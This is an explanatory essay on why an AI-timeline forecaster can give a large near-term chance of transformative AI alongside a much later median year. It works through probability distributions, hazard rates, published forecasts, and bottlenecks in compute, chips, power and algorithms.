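# Why a forecaster can see a large chance of transformative AI soon and still give a much later median year

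## What does a forecaster mean by a date for transformative AI?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories use these forecasts to decide what to prepare for and how fast. People usually quote a timeline as a single year, but that year normally summarizes a spread of probabilities, with some chance on next year, some on the 2030s, and some on dates that nobody now working on AI will live to see.

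Quoting only part of that spread can make a consistent forecaster sound confused. Toby Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. In a July 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he told Wiblin (2026) that transformative AI could well arrive before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, "but we probably won't" have it by then. He also gave 2038 as his median, the year by which he thinks the chance reaches 50%. Someone who heard only one of these remarks would count Ord either among the people expecting upheaval within a few years or among those who think the world has more than a decade, depending on the remark.

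Ord had already described this pattern in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay. People worried about AI tend to say that the world could change completely in a few years, and more conservative people reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord thinks much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution, and that both statements are true under his own distribution.

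### Which event the date refers to

Transformative AI usually means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in 2016, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often turn it into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

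Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), the other common term in these forecasts, is defined by its abilities. Definitions of AGI vary a lot, but it roughly means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. An AI company could in principle have an AGI running in its data centre for some time before anything unusual appeared in economic statistics, so a forecast date for one is not necessarily a date for the other.

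Ord's own threshold is the point at which AI brings "civilisational changes". He gives three rough examples: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this point because many plans need to produce results before the world changes that much, and the change would probably disrupt any still under way. When he gives numbers, he tightens the definition a little, to AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

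This is still vague, as Ord says. He compares it to hiking up a mountain whose upper slopes are in cloud. From the valley, hikers can see that they will enter the cloud, so they can bring ropes for the stretch with poor visibility. But the haze thickens gradually as they climb, so nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. A forecaster may likewise struggle to name the year in which AI became transformative, even after it has happened. In March 2026, Ord thought it was already becoming unclear in this way whether AGI had arrived. An article in *Nature* that February had argued that existing systems qualified, and although Ord sets a higher bar, he found the matter debatable.

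Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the definition in *Broad Timelines* more closely. One pointed out that Ord's three examples could plausibly arrive years apart, with the ability to take over perhaps coming well after the other two, and that a careful forecaster would need three separate (though related) distributions. A second reader thought the gap would be short because, by the time half of all people were unemployable and technological progress had doubled, AI systems would be doing so much AI research that vastly more powerful ones would soon follow. The first reader then softened the claim. A third asked which people the "half" referred to, given that about a quarter of the world's workers were in primary agricultural production in 2019.

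The first reader seems right about the principle, whatever the size of the gaps. A definition that joins its examples with "or" is met as soon as one of them happens, while one that uses "and" is met only once all of them have. Ord uses "or" in his general definition but "and" in the version attached to his numbers, so his 2038 is a date for the more demanding definition.

### The terms, with a railway as the example

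The opening date of a railway line is easier to forecast than the date of transformative AI in one respect, because everyone will agree on the day the line opens. Suppose a city is building a line, and in December 2026 a forecaster thinks it will most likely open in 2028. The builder might go bankrupt, which would delay the opening to 2036, and there is a small chance that the city abandons the line.

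| Year of opening | Probability | Cumulative probability | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| 2029 | 20% | 65% | 36% |
| 2030 | 10% | 75% | 29% |
| 2031 | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 2032–2035 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 2036 | 15% | 95% | 75% |
| Never | 5% | | |

The second column is a *probability distribution*, which lists every possible outcome with the chance the forecaster gives it. These chances add up to 100%. Adding them from the top of the column down to a given year gives the *cumulative probability*, the chance that the line has opened by the end of that year. By the end of 2029, it is 65%. The *near-term share* is the total for the next few years, which here is 80% for the five years from 2027 to 2031.

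The *mode* is the single most likely year, 2028. The *median* is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2029. Two people who both accept this table could name different years if one gives the mode and the other the median. The line probably won't have opened by the end of 2028, even though that is its most likely year, because the cumulative probability by then is only 45%.

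An *80% interval* runs from the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the year in which it reaches 90%. For the railway, the interval is 2027 to 2036.

The *yearly chance*, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It equals the year's probability divided by the probability still left when the year begins. For 2029, that is 20% divided by 55%, or about 36%. This is slightly higher than the yearly chance for 2028, even though the opening is more likely to happen in 2028, because earlier dates have been ruled out by the start of 2029 and less probability is left to divide by.

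The *tail* is the probability that the event happens late or never. The railway's tail is the 15% chance of 2036 plus the 5% chance of abandonment.

The *mean* is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability. It has no finite value if the forecaster puts 5% on "never", because that amounts to putting the 5% infinitely far away. If the forecaster put that 5% on the year 2127 instead, the mean would be about 2035. If it were on the year 3027, the mean would be about 2080. The median is 2029 in all three cases. A forecaster can still average over only the cases in which the line does open, which gives a date between 2029 and 2030, but this answers a different question.

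A forecast has a median year only if the forecaster gives the event at least a 50% chance of ever happening. If a forecaster puts 55% on "never", the cumulative probability levels off at 45% and there is no median. The upper end of an 80% interval is the year when the cumulative probability reaches 90%, so it doesn't exist if the chance of "never" is above 10%.

Karnofsky once gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes this forecast because Eli Lifland, a forecaster at that organisation, held roughly the same view in 2021. These chances are cumulative, so the median is 2060, and about a third of the probability lies beyond 2100. Karnofsky could state the median without deciding how to split that third between the 22nd century and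 "never".

### Two forecasts from early 2026

Ord's essay sets out two complete distributions. The first is by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He forecasts when there will be an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which his group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of reaching this milestone by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

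Ord also splits Kokotajlo's probabilities by US presidential term. The last two columns below come from dividing his figures as in the railway example, counting from January 2026.

| Period | Probability | Chance if it has not happened before | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | about 10% |
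| After January 2037 | 24% | | 6% or less until 2050 |

Kokotajlo is known as a leading voice for short timelines, but he put nearly a quarter of his probability after January 2037. The table also shows that the mode and the highest yearly chance fell at different times, as they did for the railway. His most likely single year was 2028, but the average yearly chance was highest in the term after that.

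Some newspapers misreported how these forecasts changed because they confused the mode with the median. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 2027 was its authors' modal year, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved about two and a half years later, to December 2030. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers instead compared the old mode with a newer date that came from running the group's model on median settings. The AI Futures Project published a clarification partly to correct them.

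The second distribution is Ord's own, for transformative AI in his stricter sense. It has a similar shape to Kokotajlo's but is much wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years after March 2026. He gives transformative AI a roughly 10% chance of arriving by early 2029, 20% by early 2031, 50% by 2038 and 90% by about 2126. The last 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives.

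The presidential term ends within a couple of months of the three-year mark Ord gave in the interview, so going by these figures, he seems to have meant a chance of roughly 1 in 10 when he said "could well". That is compatible with "probably won't" and with a median in 2038, but it's lower than many listeners would guess from the words alone.

A disagreement over what counts as transformative AI can halve the near-term probability while barely moving the median. Suppose two people accept Ord's picture of how AI will develop, but one uses a stricter definition and so would always date the event two years later. If the other shares Ord's probabilities, the stricter person's chance for the next five years equals Ord's chance for the next three, which is 10%, whereas Ord's chance for the next five is 20%. The stricter person's median is 2040, only two years later than Ord's 2038.

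For the same reason, the eight years between Kokotajlo's median and Ord's may partly reflect a difference in what they were forecasting, rather than disagreement about timing. Kokotajlo was forecasting what an AI system can do, while Ord's event also requires science and technology to be moving at twice their earlier speed, which could take longer. It is hard to tell from the published numbers how much of the gap this explains. The two forecasts also overlap considerably, with both giving at least a 10% chance of arrival within about three years and at least 10% for dates after 2050.

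Wide distributions like this are common in the field. Ord cites the research group Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Both distributions in the Forethought essay date from early 2026. Ord gave the same median in July, but Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast much earlier. In November, he and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65% in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

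## How can a large chance soon fit with a median decades away?

The median is the year when the cumulative probability of transformative AI reaches 50%. That probability may climb steadily, or it may climb quickly for a few years and then so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% for decades. A forecaster who expects the second pattern will give a large chance of transformative AI soon and a late median, without contradiction.

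### Two branches

In the fast branch, transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In the slow branch it doesn't, and its chance of arriving in each later year is low. The fast branch has probability p, which is also the near-term share, and the slow branch has probability 1 − p.

Now pick a date after the near-term period, and let G be the chance that the event has happened by then if the world is in the slow branch. The cumulative probability at that date is

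p + (1 − p) × G

The median is the date at which this total equals 0.5. Solving for G, it is the date by which the slow branch alone has reached

G = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

This only works if p is below 50%. At 50% or more, the median falls within the fast branch.

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly at 6 percentage points a year from 2027 to 2031. If it hasn't arrived by January 2032, the forecaster gives it a 1.5% chance in each later year that begins without it. The median is the date when the total probability reaches 50%, so the years after 2031 must add 20 percentage points. There is a 70% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by January 2032, so the probability of arrival after that, given that it hasn't already happened, must reach 0.2 / 0.7, or 28.6%. The probability that another t years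 pass without it is 0.985 to the power t, which falls to 71.4% when t is ln(0.714) / ln(0.985), or about 22.3 years. Counting from January 2032, the median is in April 2054.

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Yearly chance if it has not happened before | Cumulative probability at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2029 | 6% | 6.8% | 18% |
| 2031 | 6% | 7.9% | 30% |
| 2036 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
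| 2041 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 40% |
| 2051 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 48% |
| 2054 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 51% |
| 2061 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 56% |
| 2100 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 75% |

The cumulative probability reaches 30% in five years but takes more than 22 additional years to reach 50%, the median. The 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2160.

A forecaster who was sure of being in the slow branch would give a median of late 2077, when the probability in that branch reaches 50%. The overall median is still 23 years earlier, because the fast branch has already contributed 30 of the 50 percentage points needed.

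### How far the yearly chance has to fall

The median in this example is late because the yearly chance rises from 6% in 2027 to 7.9% in 2031 but then drops to 1.5%.

Suppose another forecaster also puts 30% on the next five years but expects the yearly chance to stay constant. A 30% chance over five years equals about 6.9% a year, and at that rate the cumulative probability reaches 50% in September 2036. The near-term chance therefore explains a median in the mid-2030s at the latest, and all of the delay from 2036 to 2054 comes from the first forecaster's belief that the yearly chance will be much lower later.

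Smaller near-term chances don't require this. If a forecaster gives 10% for the next five years, that matches a constant yearly chance of 2.1%, which puts the median almost 33 years away, in late 2059. So a forecaster who says "10% within five years, median around 2060" may think the yearly chance will stay about the same, while one who says "30% within five years, median around 2054" must expect it to fall.

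Published forecasts differ a lot in how far the yearly chance falls. In *My AI Opinions*, a mid-2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. If each date means the end of the year, his yearly chance averages about 17% until the end of 2027 and about 6% afterwards. The later rate is still four times the slow-branch figure in the running example, so his median is only about eight years away.

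*Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI, under the site's four-part definition, a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The probability takes four years to rise from 25% to 50%, so the yearly chance hardly falls over this period, if it falls at all. The same rise takes seven years in Alexander's forecast and 23 in the running example, from early 2031 to 2054. All of these forecasts reach 25% within about five years, but their medians are spread over two decades.

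The near-term share can't be inferred from a late median either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 from its expert panel in June 2026. A median at the end of 2050 could come from a 5% share in the next five years followed by a yearly chance of 3.3% from 2032, or from a 35% share followed by a yearly chance of 1.4%.

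The panel's date is also conditional. The institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the expected year if they do. If a respondent answers 80% and 2050, and means 2050 as the median within that 80%, their chance by 2050 is only 40%, so their unconditional median is later.

### Why the median moves so easily

Suppose the forecaster in the running example keeps the 1.5% yearly chance for the slow branch and changes only the near-term share.

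| Near-term share | What the slow branch must reach | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.4% | around the end of 2070 |
| 30% | 28.6% | April 2054 |
| 45% | 9.1% | April 2038 |
| 55% | nothing | July 2031 |

In the last two rows, one forecaster thinks transformative AI is slightly less likely than not to arrive within five years, and the other thinks it is slightly more likely than not. Their probabilities are close, but their medians are almost seven years apart. If the second forecaster's probability rose another 10 points, to 65%, the median would move only eight months earlier, to November 2030.

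The slow branch affects the median just as much. With the near-term share fixed at 30%, a yearly chance of 1% after that puts the median in mid-2065, and 2% puts it in August 2048. A forecaster probably can't determine from today's evidence whether the right number for the 2040s is 1% or 2%, but the choice moves the median by 17 years. Allowing for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives has a similar effect. If the forecaster moves 20 of the slow branch's 70 percentage points to "never" and keeps 1.5% a year for the other 50, the median goes from 2054 to 2065.

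This is because so little probability lies near 2054. Each year around then adds about three quarters of a percentage point. If the forecaster moves one point from the years after 2054 to the years before, the median becomes about 16 months earlier. In the 55% forecast, each year around the median holds 11 points, so the same change moves the median by about a month.

A little extra data moves a median by an amount inversely proportional to the density there, meaning how much probability lies close to the median, so halving the density doubles the movement. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives the general formula in its comparison of ways to estimate a distribution from unreliable data.

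Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. In a clinical trial, the median survival time is the point by which half the patients have died, and it is hard to pin down if few deaths happen around then. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1977 guide, gives an example in which the curve showing the share of patients still alive is nearly flat close to 50%. The median is 210 days, but it would have been 630 days if two of the early deaths had not happened. The guide calls median survival times "very unreliable" unless the death rate is still high around the median. A forecaster's uncertainty comes from rough judgments about the 2050s rather than from a shortage of deaths near the median, but the flat curve magnifies small errors in the same way.

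This makes news about a median hard to interpret. The forecaster in the running example could move their median from 2054 to 2044 just by raising the near-term share from 30% to 40%, with no new opinion about anything after 2031, but the announcement would sound like a large change of mind.

When the near-term share is close to 50%, a change in it can also move the median from a near date to a much later one. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, a range centered on 50%. At 65%, the median is before 2028 whatever the forecaster thinks about later years. At 35%, the median is the date by which the AI has arrived in 23% of the remaining cases. A yearly chance of 15% from 2028 would put that date in August 2029, while 1.5% would put it in 2045. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are presumably much closer to the 15% rate. They all expect the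 Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones, to come in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

### The same shape from one smooth curve

A forecaster can make this kind of forecast without believing in two separate branches. Many distributions over waiting times have an early peak and a long tail, because the event can't happen before today but could happen very late.

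The log-normal distribution is the usual example. Under a log-normal, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve, so a wait of less than half the median is exactly as likely as a wait of more than double the median. If the median is 12 years, for example, a wait of less than 6 years is as likely as one of more than 24. The spread depends on the standard deviation of the logarithm. A value of 1.08 corresponds to a factor of about 2.9, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 4 years (12 divided by 2.9) and 35 years (12 multiplied by 2.9).

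With a median of 12 years and a log standard deviation of 1.08:

- The chance within five years is 21%. Five years is (ln 5 − ln 12) / 1.08, or 0.81 standard deviations, below the median, and 21% of a bell curve lies further down than that.
- The mode is 12 × e^(−1.08²), or about 3.7 years.
- The mean is 12 × e^(1.08²/2), or about 21.5 years.

Someone with this distribution could truthfully claim a four-year, 12-year or 21-year timeline. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a LessWrong post, criticizes people for quoting such numbers in conversation without saying which statistic they mean. The author guesses that most people mean the median. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

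This curve closely matches the early part of Toby Ord's forecast, whose median was also 12 years away when he gave it. Both reach about 10% after 3 years and about 21% after 5. But this curve reaches 90% after 48 years, while his takes 100. It leaves only 2.5% for dates more than a century away, compared with his 10%.

Widening the log-normal doesn't fix this, because the ends of its 80% interval are always the same factor away from the median. The lower end of Ord's interval is a quarter of his median, while the upper end is more than eight times his median. A log-normal with his median and an 80% interval reaching 100 years would put 10% on the first 17 months and 30% on the first five years, much more than he believes. A log-normal that matched his near-term probabilities would have a lighter tail than his.

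Contributors to a LessWrong thread, *What's a good probability distribution family*, had a similar worry. One called the log-normal a good first guess but thought its tails were too small at both ends, and suggested alternatives including the log-logistic, a similar curve with heavier tails. For Ord's forecast, only the far tail is too small. The log-logistic wouldn't help much, because it also stretches equally in both directions. Fitted to the same 10% and 50% points, it puts 3.4% of the probability more than a century away.

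A more important difference between this smooth curve and the running example is how the yearly chance changes over time. Under the log-normal, it starts at about 1%, climbs to 6.5% in the sixth and seventh years, and then declines gently. It is still about 5% after 20 years and 3% after 50. Most of the gap between the mode and the median arises because a similar yearly chance applies to fewer and fewer cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. Ord's numbers imply a yearly chance that rises at first, from an average of about 4.4% in the first five years to 6.5% in the next seven. His 20% within five years and his median of 2038 therefore fit together without any drop in the yearly chance before the median.

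A log-normal can't realistically match the running example, which puts 30% on the first five years and the median in 2054. It would need a log standard deviation of about 3.2, which would make its 80% interval run from five months to about 1,700 years. It would also put 15% on the first year alone and peak about seven hours after the start of January 2027. Nobody believes that, so a forecaster with a near-term share that large and a median that late needs something like the two branches, with a yearly chance that falls sharply at some point.

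People sometimes use "log-normal" loosely for this second pattern. In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel wrote that "AGI timelines are very lognormal" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), because he expected the yearly probability to collapse after this decade, when companies can no longer scale up training compute so quickly. A sudden collapse at a known time is closer to the two-branch forecast than to a log-normal like the one above, whose yearly chance declines slowly over decades.

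### What the arithmetic rules out

A forecaster's distribution can take many shapes, but a chance above 50% by a given year rules out a later median. If someone puts 55% on transformative AI by the end of 2031, their median can't be later than 2031. Anyone who gives that 55% and a later median for the same event has made a mistake or is using "median" to mean something else, perhaps a best guess about what will happen if transformative AI doesn't arrive by then.

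The cumulative probability can't fall as the date gets later. If the event has happened by 2030, it has also happened by 2035, so "by 2035" must be at least as likely. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes among its tests for AI forecasters the general rule that a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. The chance of the event happening in a particular year can still fall by any amount from one year to the next. A forecaster may also lower the chance for 2030 after new evidence, since the rule only compares probabilities held at the same time.

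A cumulative probability can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing exponentially. One contributor to the LessWrong thread proposed that the probability of AGI grows exponentially, with 10% for 2030, 50% for 2035 and 99% for 2040, and another pointed out this problem. The three numbers are coherent, but they describe a curve that has to flatten as it gets close to 100%.

Some forecasts follow all these rules and still look odd. Alexander gives a "modal scenario" in which AGI comes in about 2031, but his percentages put 25 points on the years up to the end of 2027 and another 25 on the seven years after that. For 2031 to be the most likely year, it would need more than half of the second 25 points, leaving very little for the other six years. He probably means a typical story of how things might go, rather than the year he considers most likely.

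Asking about each date separately can easily produce real contradictions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a November 2026 paper, describes incoherence as the normal case for forecasters built on language models, since people query the model about each event independently and nothing forces the answers to agree. The paper also warns against careless repairs. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% by 2030 and 35% by 2035. At least one number must be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Raising the second to 40% would remove the contradiction, but it would also mean the event has no chance of happening between 2030 and 2035.

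## Why would the yearly chance fall if nothing happens by about 2030?

Forecasters who expect the yearly chance to fall sharply usually reason that AI has improved quickly because companies have been increasing the resources behind it at a rate they can't sustain. The argument has four steps:

1. AI progress comes mostly from growth in two inputs: compute, and the labour of the researchers who find better algorithms.
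2. Both inputs are growing unusually fast.
3. Money, chips, electricity and qualified people will start to run short around 2030, so this growth will slow.
4. The faster AI improves in a given year, the likelier it is to become transformative in that year.

If all four hold, the yearly chance peaks while the inputs are growing fastest and then drops.

Dwarkesh Patel predicted in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the yearly chance would fall sharply after this decade. "It's either this decade or bust," he wrote, though he explained that by "bust" he only meant a lower probability per year. The compute used to train leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, power and even the size of the economy would prevent such growth after 2030. Progress would then depend mainly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found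 the easy improvements, at least within deep learning, the approach based on large neural networks that underlies current AI.

### Two earlier forecasts with the same logic

Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast when transformative AI would become affordable. Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing power to judge how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, which she pictured as able to do almost everything a remote worker can. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, hardware would get cheaper and developers would become willing to spend more. She put the chance at about 15% by 2036, with a median around 2052.

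In 2022 she changed her forecast to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, partly because she had lowered her threshold and now thought automating most AI research work would be enough. These numbers imply a yearly chance of about 2% until 2030, 4% from then to 2036, 6% from 2036 to 2040, and only 2% in the 2040s.

One reader found the drop after 2040 surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that it might not be a mistake, because developers were spending so little on training in 2022 that they could increase the amount quickly, and each increase raised the odds of transformative AI. By the 2040s or 2050s they would be spending tens of billions of dollars, and increasing that further would be much harder. The reader agreed that growth would slow eventually, but said a forecaster would have to be quite sure it would slow around 2040 to predict such a sharp drop then.

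Companies are already spending tens of billions on AI chip clusters, so people who make this argument today put the slowdown around 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions held up well, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave figures for each bottleneck in March 2025, in the first version of the organization's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* He revised the figures in October 2026.

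| Bottleneck | March 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A $10 billion training run in 2028 is affordable. The next tenfold increase costs hundreds of billions, more than the big technology companies' annual profits. | Going 100 times beyond the clusters planned for 2028 costs trillions. AI revenue could reach trillions in one to three years on current trends. |
| Chips | The main manufacturer can comfortably make 5 times as many AI chips, but 50 times would be a huge challenge. | AI chips already take about half of the most advanced production capacity. |
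| Electricity | AI uses at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and at least 40% after another tenfold increase. | The shares are the same, but AI companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for power. |
| Researchers | The workforce can keep growing until about 2030. | The same. |

In 2025 Todd simplified the future into two scenarios. Either AI would become capable of transformative effects by about 2030, or progress would slow and the world would look fairly normal. He put them at roughly 50:50, but said his estimate for the first could be from 30% to 80% depending on the day. At 80%, his median would have been before 2030, while at 30%, with a yearly chance of 1.5% from 2031, it would have been around 2053.

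### When will growth in compute slow?

The world's AI computing capacity is still growing very fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI data showing that it doubles every seven months, so it more than triples each year.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the leading AI chips, and some of this growth came from giving them a larger share of its most advanced production lines, which used to make mostly phone chips. This raised output quickly, but the share is now about half, so it can double only once more. After that, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced ones come from a single company, ASML.

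Todd thinks that even if ASML ran at full capacity, it might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. He estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. Three years fits a case where algorithms keep improving at their current rate, and five fits one where they slow down as much as compute does.

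OpenAI's own plans point to a similar date. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the company's projected compute spending and found that growth would stay close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slow.

Funding could run short before chips do. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading AI labs, tighter financing and delays to US data centres. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (2026), by the investment blogger 456X Semi-AI, puts the new forecast for 2027 at $627 billion. Spending would therefore grow about 14% a year between 2027 and 2030, after roughly doubling each year until recently.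 But the blogger attributes most of the cut to lower prices rather than fewer chips, so growth in compute would slow less than growth in spending.

Electricity is another limit. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that the US grid is becoming the biggest bottleneck for AI.

High enough revenue could loosen all of these limits. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, little compared with the trillions that AI might earn, and electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. But power plants and chip factories take years to build, however much customers will pay. Growth in compute will probably start to slow between 2028 and 2030, though it doesn't stop in any of these estimates.

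### Would AI progress slow with it?

Whitfill and colleagues built a model to answer this question. They used the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures for each new AI model. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time.

In their theory, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and the experiments also need compute. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when compute growth slows. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which gives a simple rule:

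future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. Under OpenAI's spending projection, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years, because AI would reach it later even without the slowdown, so more of the remaining progress would have to happen during the slow period.

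The theory also implies that time horizons should rise with compute in the same regular way whatever the algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each a family of models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute. The results were close to the theory's prediction, though the rise flattened somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

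These delays now look too long because they are based on time horizons doubling every seven months. Since 2024 the doubling time has been about four months, according to 80,000 Hours. In September 2026 the best models could do three-hour tasks with 80% success. A month of work is about 170 hours, which is nearly six doublings away. At the recent pace, AI would be able to do month-long tasks around August 2028, before most of the slowdown.

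The faster pace also casts doubt on the rule itself, because it suggests that a new method can speed up progress without a matching jump in compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its combined index of benchmarks to April 2024. This was roughly when labs turned to reasoning models, which they train by rewarding correct solutions (a form of reinforcement learning). Labs weren't scaling up the older kind of training any faster at the time, and Todd thinks that, if anything, they slowed that scaling because the new method worked better.

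New methods can later reach the same limit, though. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so labs could expand it very quickly. It now uses most of the total and can grow only as fast as the total does. Todd expects at least one more advance of this kind by 2030, because they have come every year or two, but only if compute and research talent keep increasing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he suggests that a recent jump by Anthropic's models may partly reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Such an increase brings forward gains that would have come later, and the company couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate.

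### How much of the progress comes from algorithms?

Compute may matter less than the argument assumes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is only about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

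The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Even if they did, a model can evidently reach the frontier without an enormous training run.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. Todd uses a threefold gain in efficiency a year, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at 16 to 60 times. That range is based on the models that reached a given capability with the least training compute, even if other models had reached it earlier, so it probably overstates how fast the frontier moves.

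A shortage of chips slows progress less if algorithms contribute more. Suppose compute growth falls from 4 times a year to 1.56 times. If better algorithms make each unit of compute 3 times as effective each year, the combined growth rate of compute and algorithms falls by 38%. If they make it 6 times as effective, the combined rate falls by 30%.

This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute is scarce, which may be wrong. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Some ideas also help only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made large-scale training 10 to 50 times more efficient, and that such advances do little or even hurt at small scale. If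 training runs stopped growing, researchers would no longer get the extra gains from applying these ideas at larger scales.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this effect is real but small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured gain should come from growing scale. He wants the companies to publish the data that would settle this.

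Kaplan's statement weakens the argument from slowing inputs but doesn't refute it. The compute used in a final training run is weak evidence of how much the company used to find the algorithms, and a chip shortage would affect both the training run and the search for algorithms.

### Could AI revenue and AI researchers prevent the slowdown?

Todd describes the next few years as a race. AI may earn enough to pay for its own expansion before investors run out of money, and it may become good enough at research to do the work of the human researchers that companies can't find.

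The leading AI companies' revenue has been growing faster each year. Todd estimates it at about $100 billion a year, after it grew by a factor of 3 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 5.5 in the first nine months of 2026. At the 2026 rate, it would reach $10 trillion in less than three years. He guesses that AI systems that generate that much revenue could do most remote work.

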